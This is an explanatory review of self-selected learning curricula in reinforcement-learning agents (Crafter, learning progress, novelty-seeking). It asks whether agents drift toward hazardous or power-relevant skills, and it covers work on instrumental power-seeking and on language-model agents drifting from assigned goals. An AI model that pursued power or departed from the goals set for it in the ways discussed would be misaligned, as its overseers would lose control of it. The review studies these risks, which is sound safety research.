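# Which skills self-selected learning curricula drift toward, and whether that drift can be steered

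## How an agent chooses what to practice

A self-selected curriculum is a sequence of practice tasks that a learning system picks or generates for itself. The idea dates to the early 1990s, when programs were rewarded for encountering things they could not yet predict. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces it from those curiosity methods to agents that invent and practice their own goals, then to systems that keep widening the range of problems they train on, and recently to language models that write their own exercises. This approach is attractive because nobody has to design the curriculum. But it leaves open which skills the system will practice, and in particular whether it will drift toward skills that are dangerous or that increase its influence, without anyone having asked for them.

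*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with rules borrowed from Minecraft, as a test for learning agents. The player moves around a 64-by-64 map of grassland, lakes, mountains and caves and has 17 actions. It can cut wood, mine stone, build a table or a furnace, make pickaxes and swords, fight zombies, plant saplings, sleep, or just walk about. Food, water and rest run down over time, so a player that does nothing dies. The paper lists 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to collecting a diamond. In one version of the benchmark, the agent gets a point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. In the other, it sees the screen but gets no points, so researchers can observe what it does with its budget of a million steps and whether that changes between the first hundred thousand and the last.

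### The loop

Most agents that set their own goals share one loop. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) writes it out as an algorithm. "Choosing" is shorthand throughout for a procedure that computes some numbers and draws a task. The following breakdown of the loop uses Crafter as its setting.

1. A goal space fixes what the agent can aim at: "have wood", say, or "stand next to water", or "have a sword". Engineers usually write it by hand, though some agents build it from situations they have already met.
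2. A generator puts forward candidates from that space. It can be a plain random draw, or a language model that proposes tasks in words, as in the Minecraft agent Voyager.
3. A selection signal ranks the candidates. It might be learning progress (how fast success on a task has been changing lately), novelty, difficulty, control over the surroundings, or a language model's opinion of what is worth trying.
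4. The learner makes an attempt, with the chosen goal as one of its inputs.
5. A success check decides whether the attempt reached the goal. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a system with machine-written skills, the check for crafting a wooden sword is that the inventory holds at least one sword. The entry also lists what must be true beforehand: some wood in hand and a crafting table nearby.
6. A memory stores what happened. The learner trains on it, the selection signal updates, and the next choice starts from the altered record.

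The selection signal matters because goal spaces are usually too big to master. Colas and colleagues point out that some goals are trivial, some are impossible, some can be reached only by luck, and some require more basic skills first. An agent that spread its attempts evenly across goals would waste many of them.

The goals an agent picks in these experiments can differ from the skills it trains, because many agents learn from a failed attempt by relabeling it, in hindsight, as a successful attempt at something else. An agent that sets out for water and ends up beside a tree can learn how to reach trees. Some curiosity-driven agents don't represent goals at all. They are rewarded for unfamiliar or informative experience, so an observer has to infer what they are practicing from their behavior.

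### Reward, and whose it is

Nearly all of this rests on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a number called the reward. At each step the agent is in some situation, takes an action, lands in a new situation and receives a reward. The rule that turns situations into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected total

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

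goes up, where the discount factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the policy also takes a goal as input, one network can learn many behaviors. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, define a skill accordingly: a policy, given a goal.

An agent does the same calculations with a reward whatever its source. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes extrinsic reward as coming from an external source and relating directly to the task the designers want done. The point an agent earns for each achievement in Crafter is extrinsic. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment.

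*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivation by why the agent acts, not by whether the motive arises inside it. Hunger arises inside the body, but the paper classes it as extrinsic because the agent acts to get food. A student who does mathematics homework out of interest has an intrinsic motive, while a classmate who does it for the grade has an extrinsic one. Engineers often combine the two kinds of reward in a weighted sum, $r = \alpha r_{\text{int}} + \beta r_{\text{ext}}$. Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves a purely intrinsic reward, in which nothing expresses what the designers would like.

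Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. Such an agent still receives a reward when it succeeds, but the reward isn't extrinsic because it shows only that the agent reached the goal it picked, not that the goal was better than another. If the agent picks "have wood" and gets wood, it receives 1, and it would also have received 1 for picking "stand next to water" and getting there. The *CODE-SHARP* skill entries for mining stone, crafting a stone pickaxe and crafting a wooden sword each assign a reward of 1, so if such an agent came to favor swords, the size of the reward would not be the reason. A designer who raised the sword's reward to 5 would have added an extrinsic reward.

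This distinction is less clear than it sounds. In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, an engineer wrote the goal space and the success checks. A check that reads Crafter's internal inventory counter, which the game hides from the player, would fail Belikov's test. Whether a program is "autotelic" also depends on what one counts as part of the agent. The same program qualifies if its goal-picking code is moved from the training script into the "agent". Still, designers who write the goal space limit what the agent can practice without rewarding it for preferring one goal over another, and this narrower claim is the one that matters for drift.

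### Drift and its causes

Let $g$ be a kind of skill, such as woodcutting or fighting, and let $p_t(g)$ be the share of practice that goes to $g$ around time $t$ in training, with the shares adding up to one. Drift is a change in $p_t$ over training that no one asked for. An agent that devotes a tenth of its attempts to swordplay throughout training has not drifted, even if it becomes very good at swordplay. The unit of practice also needs to be stated, because shares of attempts, game steps and training updates can differ, especially with hindsight relabeling.

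Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study "goal drift", in which a language-model agent departs from a goal that someone assigned. For instance, they told agents running a simulated stock portfolio to minimize carbon emissions, then measured how far the agents' purchases strayed from that goal under pressure to chase profit. Drift in a self-selected curriculum is different because the agent has no assigned goal to depart from.

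Few experiments report $p_t$ directly. Hafner's main figures are success rates, meaning the percentage of training episodes in which an agent unlocked an achievement at least once, pooled over the whole run. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) does track behavior over time, comparing adults, children and trained agents in Crafter. The human players had no assigned objective and saw no score. In every group the variety of situations visited rose quickly and leveled off, while empowerment, a measure of how much influence actions have on what happens next, kept climbing. None of the agents had been trained to increase empowerment. Some of this apparent drift toward control comes from the measure itself, which treats untried actions as giving almost no control and adds up over all situations, so more experience tends to raise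 the total. Empowerment also doesn't directly measure shares of practice.

When $p_t$ does move, at least three things could be moving it: the selection signal, the structure of the world, and the designers' instructions.

Hafner compared random actions with two curiosity methods in runs without external reward. RND rewards unfamiliar inputs, and Plan2Explore plans toward situations where it predicts the agent will learn. The comparison isolates the selection signal fairly well because all the agents act in the same world and none receives instructions.

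| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Plant a sapling | 44.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Craft a wooden sword | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Defeat a zombie | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Curiosity roughly doubled woodcutting and reduced planting by at least half. Swords and pickaxes rose together, so these results show no sign of a special pull toward weapons. Episodes end when the player dies, so an agent that lives longer has more chances to unlock things, and the differences don't reflect only what the agents pursued.

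The structure of an environment can tilt practice toward some skills even when the agent chooses its goals uniformly at random. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) sets out what each of the 22 achievements in Crafter requires, and 13 of them depend, directly or indirectly, on collecting wood. Counting wood collection itself, an agent that picked achievements at random would need wood for 14 of the 22, nearly two-thirds. Its practice would also shift during training, even though it still chose goals the same way. Early on, an agent trying to make an iron pickaxe would get stuck among the trees, but later it would spend time in the mountains pursuing the same goal. Someone who saw only its behavior might conclude that it had come to prefer mining.

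Designers' instructions include both prompts and the menu of goals. *HERAKLES* (2025) uses a Crafter variant whose goals range from walking up to a tree to collecting a diamond. None involves swords or fighting, so an agent there cannot drift toward choosing weapons, whatever its selection signal. Prompts are easier to overlook. *TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents together in a simulated world and uses three kinds of motivational prompt. One adds nothing to the rules of the world, and another encourages invention. The default tells each agent that it has "no set goal" and then gives examples of what it might do, including surviving, competing and fighting. If agents given that prompt start to fight, the prompt could be a cause, as could the selection signal.

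To tell the causes apart, experimenters need to change one and hold the others fixed. They can use a new signal in the same world, keep the signal but use a world where wood unlocks nothing, or give the same agent a different prompt. Experimenters have often varied the signal, because they wanted to compare signals, but far fewer have rearranged the prerequisites.

### Hazardous skills and power-relevant skills

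A hazardous skill can directly cause serious harm if someone, or the system itself, uses it outside the training setting. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a system that produces one scientific discovery after another, most of them harmless, until one enables a dangerous biological agent. They argue that the safety of such a system changes over time, because checking today's outputs may reveal little about later, stranger ones. Likewise, inspecting a curriculum only at the start may reveal little about the skills it later includes.

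A power-relevant skill widens what an agent can do across many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by scoring a starting position on how well the best possible policy would do from it, averaged over many random assignments of rewards to situations. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2, the average of a single draw, and a position with a free choice between two places to settle scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The paper proves that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries, which are common where an agent can be destroyed or shut down. The tendency comes from the layout of the environment and requires no human-like instinct. However, the proof is about optimal policies, and a half-trained agent in Crafter is far from optimal.

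Even within Crafter, hazardous skills and power-relevant skills are not always the same. Ten other achievements depend on making a wooden pickaxe, while none depends on making a sword, though swords help in fights. If Crafter were real, the sword would be more hazardous but the pickaxe would be far more power-relevant. Outside games, a skill can easily be both, as breaking into computer systems is.

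Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, and treats resources, information and staying alive as forms of power. But Tarsney also proves that options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals. In Crafter, for example, whether a thirsty player with ten logs is better placed than a well-watered one with none depends on what the player wants to do next. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from "useful" to "pursued", and again to the step from "pursued" to "pursued to a catastrophic degree". Money, for example, would help with many of a person's goals, but that doesn't mean the person will rob banks to get it. This objection has more force against predictions about what a capable agent will want than about what it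 will practice, because an agent that samples many goals will rehearse their common prerequisites whether or not it wants power.

Gathering wood is power-relevant in Crafter but harmless elsewhere. It would matter outside the game only if something more general carried over, such as a habit of stockpiling whatever opens up further options, and the new setting had something worth stockpiling and a way to get it. Thorstad discusses two small cases in which a habit persisted after it stopped being useful. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Another, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, chopped so fast in new environments that it deforested them. Thorstad doubts that such failures scale, since broadly trained language models can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Being able to explain this in conversation is reasonable evidence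 of understanding but weak evidence about what a trained policy does.

Arike and colleagues tested for something closer to the worrying case, which they call intrinsification, where a means becomes a permanent end. They told agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward cutting emissions, then checked whether the agents switched back. All four models ended up further from the original goal after longer periods of profit-seeking. But the agents sought profit because they were instructed to, and the habit existed only in the model's working context, since its weights weren't trained. The key and tree agents learned their habits in training, but from extrinsic rewards. None of the three cases shows a habit carrying over from practice that an agent chose.

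## Practicing whatever is improving fastest

An agent guided by learning progress practices whatever it has been improving at. It measures progress as the recent change in its success rate on a task or, in older systems, in its prediction error. Tasks it has mastered and tasks it cannot learn both score near zero because its results on them are not changing.

### From surprise to progress

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, was fixing a fault in an earlier design. In that design, a program learns to predict what its surroundings will do next, and it earns a reward whenever it is wrong. If part of the world is random, the program can sit there forever, always surprised and always paid, while learning nothing. The fix was to pay for changes in how reliable the predictions are. If $\Delta c_t$ is the change in estimated reliability at time $t$, the program tries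 to maximize the expected value of

$$\Delta c_1 + \gamma\,\Delta c_2 + \gamma^2\,\Delta c_3 + \dots$$

Schmidhuber had a program practice whatever it was improving at fastest in a small world with 100 states, some of which reacted at random. Its errors in predicting the non-random states fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because it stopped spending time where it couldn't improve.

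A robot that measures progress by comparing its errors now with its errors a minute ago will seem to improve whenever it switches from a hard activity to an easy one. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, avoided this by sorting the robot's experience into regions of similar situations. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors, and progress is the fall in average error within that region. The robot usually picks the action whose region shows the most progress, but sometimes acts at random.

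In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot made sounds at a toy. Some sounds made the toy move randomly, others made it jump to the robot, and others made it stand still, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, which is the easiest behavior to predict. It then moved on to the sounds that made the toy stand still, and eventually spent 85% of its time on them. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move randomly.

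The second experiment put a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat, where it could turn its head, bite and bash. In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot first acted at random, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions, mostly hitting nothing. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Then it learned to bite the toy within reach of its mouth, and finally to bash the one that would swing.

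Each run took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran the algorithm in it 200 times. In 34% of runs, the robot started by looking, and both its biting and its bashing went from aimless to aimed. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included a period of successful bashing.

Looking has two settings to learn, biting has three and bashing has four, and the robot usually took them up in that order, though in a few runs bashing came first. Someone watching might see the usual order as growing aggression, but the engineers had given the robot biting and bashing to begin with, so it had little else to move on to.

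### Scoring goals

Those systems choose actions. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used learning progress to choose goals for a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. There were four kinds of goal: reach a point, push a cube, pick up a cube and place it, and stack one cube on the other. In a tenth of its episodes the agent tests itself on a random kind of goal. Its progress on kind $i$, written $LP_i$, is its success rate over the last 300 tests of that kind minus its success rate over the 300 before. With $N$ kinds of goal, the probability of choosing kind $i$ is

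$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so four choices in ten are random.

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) studied how to estimate progress reliably. Comparing success at two nearby moments mostly measures noise, while comparing distant moments gives an outdated estimate. So they keep two moving averages for each task. The fast one, $p_{\text{fast}}$, follows recent results, and the slow one, $p_{\text{slow}}$, lags behind because it is a moving average of $p_{\text{fast}}$. The task's score is the gap between them, $|p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}|$.

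Suppose an agent can practice three tasks, and divides its practice in proportion to the gaps, with no random choices.

| Task | Recent average | Slow average | Gap | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 12% |
| Opening locks | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 88% |
| An impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Lock-opening gets $0.15/0.17$, or about 88%, of the practice because it is improving. If the second row were "tying shoelaces" with the same averages, it would also get 88%. The random choices in CURIOUS would lower the share for lock-opening to 66% and give the impossible task 13%.

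As the agent gets good at opening locks, that skill's share of practice falls. If the gap for stacking stays at 0.02, lock-opening gets a third of practice when its recent average is 0.95 and its slow average is 0.94, and none once the slow average catches up. If the agent later starts to forget, and the recent average drops to 0.75 while the slow one is still 0.95, the gap is 0.20 and lock-opening gets 91% of practice.

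The learner returns to a fading skill because learning progress is measured as the absolute value of the change in performance. If only improvement counted, a fading skill would score nothing. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that models of human and animal curiosity should use the absolute value too.

Kanitscheider and colleagues also wanted their agent to learn many tasks passably, rather than a few tasks very well. So before subtracting, they pass both averages through

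$$f(p) = \frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1-2p)}, \qquad p_\theta = 0.1,$$

which stretches differences between low success rates and squeezes differences between high ones. In the example, the gap for locks becomes $0.857 - 0.750 = 0.107$, the gap for stacking shrinks to 0.003, and the share for locks rises from 88% to about 98%. The effect is most dramatic for skills that barely work. A task with averages of 0.05 and 0.01 gets a reweighted gap of 0.24, more than twice that of lock-opening, although its success rate rose by only four points. Under this version, then, a new skill can attract a burst of practice while the agent still fails at it 95% of the time.

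Their last step makes the shares of practice differ from the simple proportions above. They standardize the scores and pass them through an S-shaped curve, which concentrates practice on roughly the top tenth of tasks but keeps one or two tasks from getting all of it.

### What the goal-choosing agents practiced

In all five plotted runs, the CURIOUS agent learned reaching first and pushing second. It then learned picking-and-placing and stacking in either order, or together. Colas and colleagues attribute the varying order to luck. A few early successes at a skill count as progress, so the agent practices that skill more and succeeds more. Two copies of the same agent in the same world can therefore practice different skills for a while.

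The agent also returned to skills it was losing. In one run, it became worse at picking-and-placing around episode 80,000 and devoted a larger share of its practice to that goal. In a separate experiment, the researchers shifted the agent's perception of one cube partway through training. The agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose goals at random. The advantage over random choice grew when the researchers added impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach.

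Colas and colleagues point out that even an agent choosing goals at random would learn the easy ones first, so the order in which skills appear is limited evidence about the selection signal. The changing choice probabilities they recorded for their agent are better evidence, because they directly show drift in shares of practice. So do the records Oudeyer and colleagues kept of how often their robot looked, bit and bashed.

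Kanitscheider and colleagues ran a much larger test in Minecraft. They asked an agent to obtain one of 107 items within five minutes, and counted an item as learned once the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. With tasks drawn evenly at random, the agent learned 17 items. A bonus for picking up any item on the list, whatever the current task, raised this to 43. The total rose to about 70 when the bonus was limited to items the agent couldn't yet reliably get, and to 82 when tasks were chosen by learning progress. Each figure comes from a single run, since a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, though the researchers say runs varied little.

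The 82 items included everything obtainable on the surface or from stone, most iron items, half the gold items and a few diamond ones. The agent learned to make both swords and hoes from wood and stone. The main divide was between materials that are easy to reach and those that are buried deep or need better tools.

The version that counted only improvement reached 79 items, but it kept forgetting and relearning many of them. For example, when the agent gets a little better at collecting saplings, it practices that more, spends more time on the surface, improves at other surface tasks, and practices those too. Meanwhile its mining skills decay, and the score doesn't register the decline. After one or two thousand training steps, the agent would start improving at mining again and quickly recover the lost items, which the authors take as a sign that much of the ability had stayed latent in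 the network. What an agent practices can therefore change a lot even when the signal, the world and the instructions stay the same. If an agent stops practicing a hazardous skill and its success rate collapses, that is weak evidence that it has lost the skill.

### Whether people follow learning progress

The theory began partly as an account of how children learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose this way by giving 382 adults four online guessing games. In each game, players saw a cartoon monster from one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest game, one visible feature determined the answer. The second game added an irrelevant feature, the third required combining two features, and the fourth had random answers. Everyone played 15 compulsory rounds of each game, then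 chose freely among them for 250 rounds. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

People who expected a test spent 37% of their time on the random game, more than on any other. Those without a goal spent the most time on the easiest game (33%). Neither group as a whole looks like an efficient learner.

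Ten and colleagues then modeled each person's choices as depending on the percentage of recent guesses they got right in a game and on their progress, meaning how much that percentage had changed. The model with both factors beat the models with only one for 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of the others. The instruction to learn changed how difficult people liked their games to be. On average, the group without a goal leaned toward games they were getting right, while the group expecting a test leaned toward games they were getting wrong. The instruction made almost no difference to the weight on progress, which was small on average in both groups and varied a lot from person to person.

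Among people who chose games mainly by how much progress they were making, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose games they were getting wrong. The progress-followers also spent less time on the random game. But nobody assigned people to these strategies, and fast learners have more progress to follow, so the strategy may not explain the whole difference.

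Other studies also suggest that learning progress is one of several influences on human curiosity. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that both factors influenced the choices of 102 children playing a touchscreen game. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress there.

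### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

Keeping two averages per goal stops working when there are so many goals that the agent rarely tries the same one twice. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) had a language-model agent estimate its progress on goals it had rarely or never tried. The agent, built on a small model with 248 million parameters, acts in a text world called Little-Zoo. It can pick things up, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to baby herbivores and feed grown herbivores to baby carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, so "grow lion" is impossible if there is no water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore.

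The system trains a second copy of the language model on the outcomes of recent attempts to estimate the probability of success on a given goal. It stores older versions of this estimator and estimates progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current version's output and an old version's. The model never outputs a verbal description of its progress. Because the estimator represents similar goals similarly, a success on one goal also shifts the estimates for related goals.

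Over 500,000 episodes, the agent using MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success on every category of possible goal. No other method did this without help from experts, and an agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered goals involving carnivores. Another agent learned faster than MAGELLAN's when the researchers sorted the goals into families for it, with all the impossible ones in a single group. On goals absent from training, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking, which assumes zero success on any new goal. MAGELLAN's error was largest for carnivore goals, at 0.30. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing from such a small model and controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world.

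An agent choosing evenly among goals would try the carnivore goals once in a thousand episodes. An agent guided by learning progress can spend most of its non-random practice on them if they are the only goals on which it is still improving. Making hazardous tasks a tiny fraction of the goal space would therefore give little protection once an agent began to succeed at them. With an estimator like MAGELLAN's, getting better at one kind of lock could also lead the agent to practice on other kinds it had never tried.

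### Where the content comes from

None of these researchers labeled tasks as hazardous and measured whether agents drifted toward them. The argument that learning progress steers agents neither toward nor away from such tasks rests on the formula, which includes success rates but not what a skill is for. The experiments are consistent with this, since difficulty and luck explain the order of skills well enough without any special preference for biting or swords.

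The resulting curriculum still isn't neutral, because whoever writes the goal space decides which skills are available and how finely to divide them. If the engineers in the lock example listed stacking as ten separate tasks, one for each color of block, and each had a gap of 0.02, the share for lock-opening would drop from 88% to 43%. The OMNI paper, which adds a language model's judgment to learning progress, reports that trivial variants of tasks can absorb practice in this way.

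Skills also differ in how easy they are to improve. Suppose a goal space includes both breaking into test computers, where a program can confirm success in seconds, and giving good medical advice, where the outcome may not be known for months. An agent guided by its measured success rate would see progress on the first long before the second. If hazardous skills happen to have quicker, clearer feedback than others, they will get more practice, even though the agent isn't selecting for hazard.

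Practicing whatever is improving fastest also gives power-relevant skills no credit for what they unlock. In Crafter, an agent would practice gathering wood heavily while learning how to do it. This would happen early, because its success at making pickaxes stays at zero until it can get wood. The agent would then stop choosing wood-gathering as a goal, but would keep doing it for the many achievements that need wood. The skill would therefore appear to fade in a record of chosen goals even though the agent was still using it constantly.

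The absolute value makes steering harder. Down-weighting lock-opening could cause the agent to forget it, which would raise the score and shift practice back to that skill.

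## Seeking novelty and surprise

Schmidhuber gave up on rewarding a program for its own prediction errors because the program could collect such rewards forever from random events. Engineers later returned to the idea, largely because measuring a large neural network's error is faster than measuring how much each observation improves the network. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four recurring ingredients of computational curiosity: a predictor that can learn, updates to it as the agent acts, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen based on that reward. Prediction-error methods change the third ingredient by rewarding the error itself.

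### Curiosity as prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. At each step the agent sees an image $x_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and sees the next image $x_{t+1}$. One network, $\phi$, turns images into shorter lists of numbers, called features. Another predicts the features of the next image. The reward is the surprisal of what happens,

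$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t),$$

so an outcome that the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 pays 0.7, and one that it gave 1/100 pays 4.6. In practice, the researchers used the squared distance between the prediction $f(x_t, a_t)$ and the actual features:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The features determine what can surprise the agent. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Features from a network with random, frozen weights worked surprisingly well, as did features trained to reveal which action the agent had just taken. The second kind tend to capture whatever the agent can affect, so they might not register a hazard outside its control.

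The agents received no reward for the score and no signal that a game had ended, but those with action-based features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features in 70%. In a large run on Super Mario Bros., the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers tend to show new things to players who are making progress. This isn't true of every game, and in some the curious agents did worse than the random agent.

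Curious agents learned skills that led to outcomes they found hard to predict. When they controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. OpenAI's blog post on this work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, reports that an agent facing the game's built-in opponent also prolonged play instead of trying to win. In Bowling, a curious agent outperformed agents trained on the score, which the researchers attribute to the scoreboard's unpredictable flashing after a strike. This result is therefore weak evidence of a pull toward scoring. Defeating Mario's bosses is similarly weak evidence of a pull toward fighting, since the bosses block the way to new levels.

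### Why curious agents stayed alive

Reinforcement learning programs usually stop counting rewards when an episode ends. That alone can teach an agent to survive. In Breakout, giving an agent one point for every step it stays alive is enough to get a high score. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, so that death only returned the agent to the start of the game.

The agents still avoided dying. The researchers' explanation is that dying sends an agent back to the beginning of the game, which is boring because the agent has seen it many times and can predict what will happen. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the player clears them, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. The agents therefore practiced survival, a power-relevant skill, without anyone rewarding them for it. The researchers didn't test their explanation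 by making death lead somewhere new.

The same reasoning can favor taking risks. Suppose an agent faces a dangerous jump. Let $V_{\text{stay}}$ be the total future novelty it expects if it turns back, $V_{\text{beyond}}$ the total if it lands safely, and $V_{\text{restart}}$ the total if it dies and starts over. If the jump succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth attempting when

$$p\,V_{\text{beyond}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{restart}} > V_{\text{stay}}.$$

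If staying is worth 10, landing 60 and restarting 8, a jump that succeeds one time in ten is worth $6 + 7.2 = 13.2$, so the agent jumps. If the program stopped counting rewards at death, $V_{\text{restart}}$ would be zero and the jump would be worth only 6, so the agent would stay.

### The noise trap

Researchers now call the endless reward from random events the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen it in their games, so they built a nine-room maze containing a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent also earned an extrinsic reward for reaching a goal room. Curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time when the maze had no television. Adding one slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually succeeded.

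A trap can also arise by accident. Researchers often make Atari controls slightly unreliable, so that the game sometimes repeats the previous action. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game set in a maze of 24 rooms, a player near a doorway therefore can't predict whether one more step will lead through it. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

Random noise draws a surprise-seeking agent away from practicing other skills, including hazardous ones. But if the noise comes from something hazardous, the agent is drawn to the hazard. A sparking electrical panel, for example, could occupy it as well as a television showing random images could.

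### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to avoid the trap by changing what the agent predicts. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $\hat f$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, learns to copy the target's output on images the agent has seen. The reward is its error on the current image:

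$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(x_t; \theta) - f(x_t) \rVert^2.$$

The target's output is meaningless in itself, but it is always the same for a given image, and the predictor is built so that it could learn to reproduce it. This removes errors caused by random outcomes or missing information, so the remaining error comes mostly from unfamiliarity, plus any failures of training. To test whether error tracks unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones.

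A novelty reward shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, so a curriculum driven by it necessarily drifts. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading and sensitivity to how the random network is set up as the two serious drawbacks of random network distillation (RND). *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) offers a variant of RND meant to correct inconsistencies in the reward.

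Without any reward for score, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. Agents that kept counting novelty after death explored more than agents that stopped, as the inequality above suggests. The agents learned to use keys because keys open doors to new rooms, but they had no incentive to keep doing so once it became routine.

The agents were also poor at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish, a player must leave two easily found doors shut and keep two keys for the last two doors. Even agents trained on both the score and the novelty bonus rarely stumbled on this strategy. Saving keys is a power-relevant skill because it keeps options open, but the immediate rewards favored spending them.

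### Dancing with skulls

In a short passage headed "Dancing with skulls", the RND paper describes agents trained on both the game score and the novelty bonus. Once such an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with "potentially dangerous objects". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

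Burda and colleagues say this "might be related" to dangerous states being hard to reach, and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An agent can stand on a safe ledge indefinitely, but jumping over a skull takes good timing, and many attempts end in death. The predictor therefore gets less training on such moments, and they remain more novel.

A plot of the bonus over one episode fits this account. The researchers label eight of its spikes as narrow escapes from an enemy, four as lost lives, and only two as picking up an object. But the skulls, lasers and bridges also move or change, so the agent may have been responding to the variety of images they produced. Adding a harmless moving object would help separate the two explanations. The paper also doesn't report how much of their time agents spent near danger or whether that share grew. Hafner's Crafter results don't show this either,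 because they record how often agents defeated zombies, not how often they approached them.

### Lava and ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) measured both exploration and deaths. Its main environment is a grid with walls, lava that ends the episode, and ice that makes movement unpredictable. The agent starts in a corner and must first pass through a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

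The study compared three intrinsic rewards. Novelty is $-\log$ of the share of past visits that went to a state, so a state with 1% of the visits earns a reward of 4.6 and one with 10% earns 2.3. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's model of what its actions do. Empowerment, covered in the next section, rewards the agent for being in states where its actions have varied and predictable effects.

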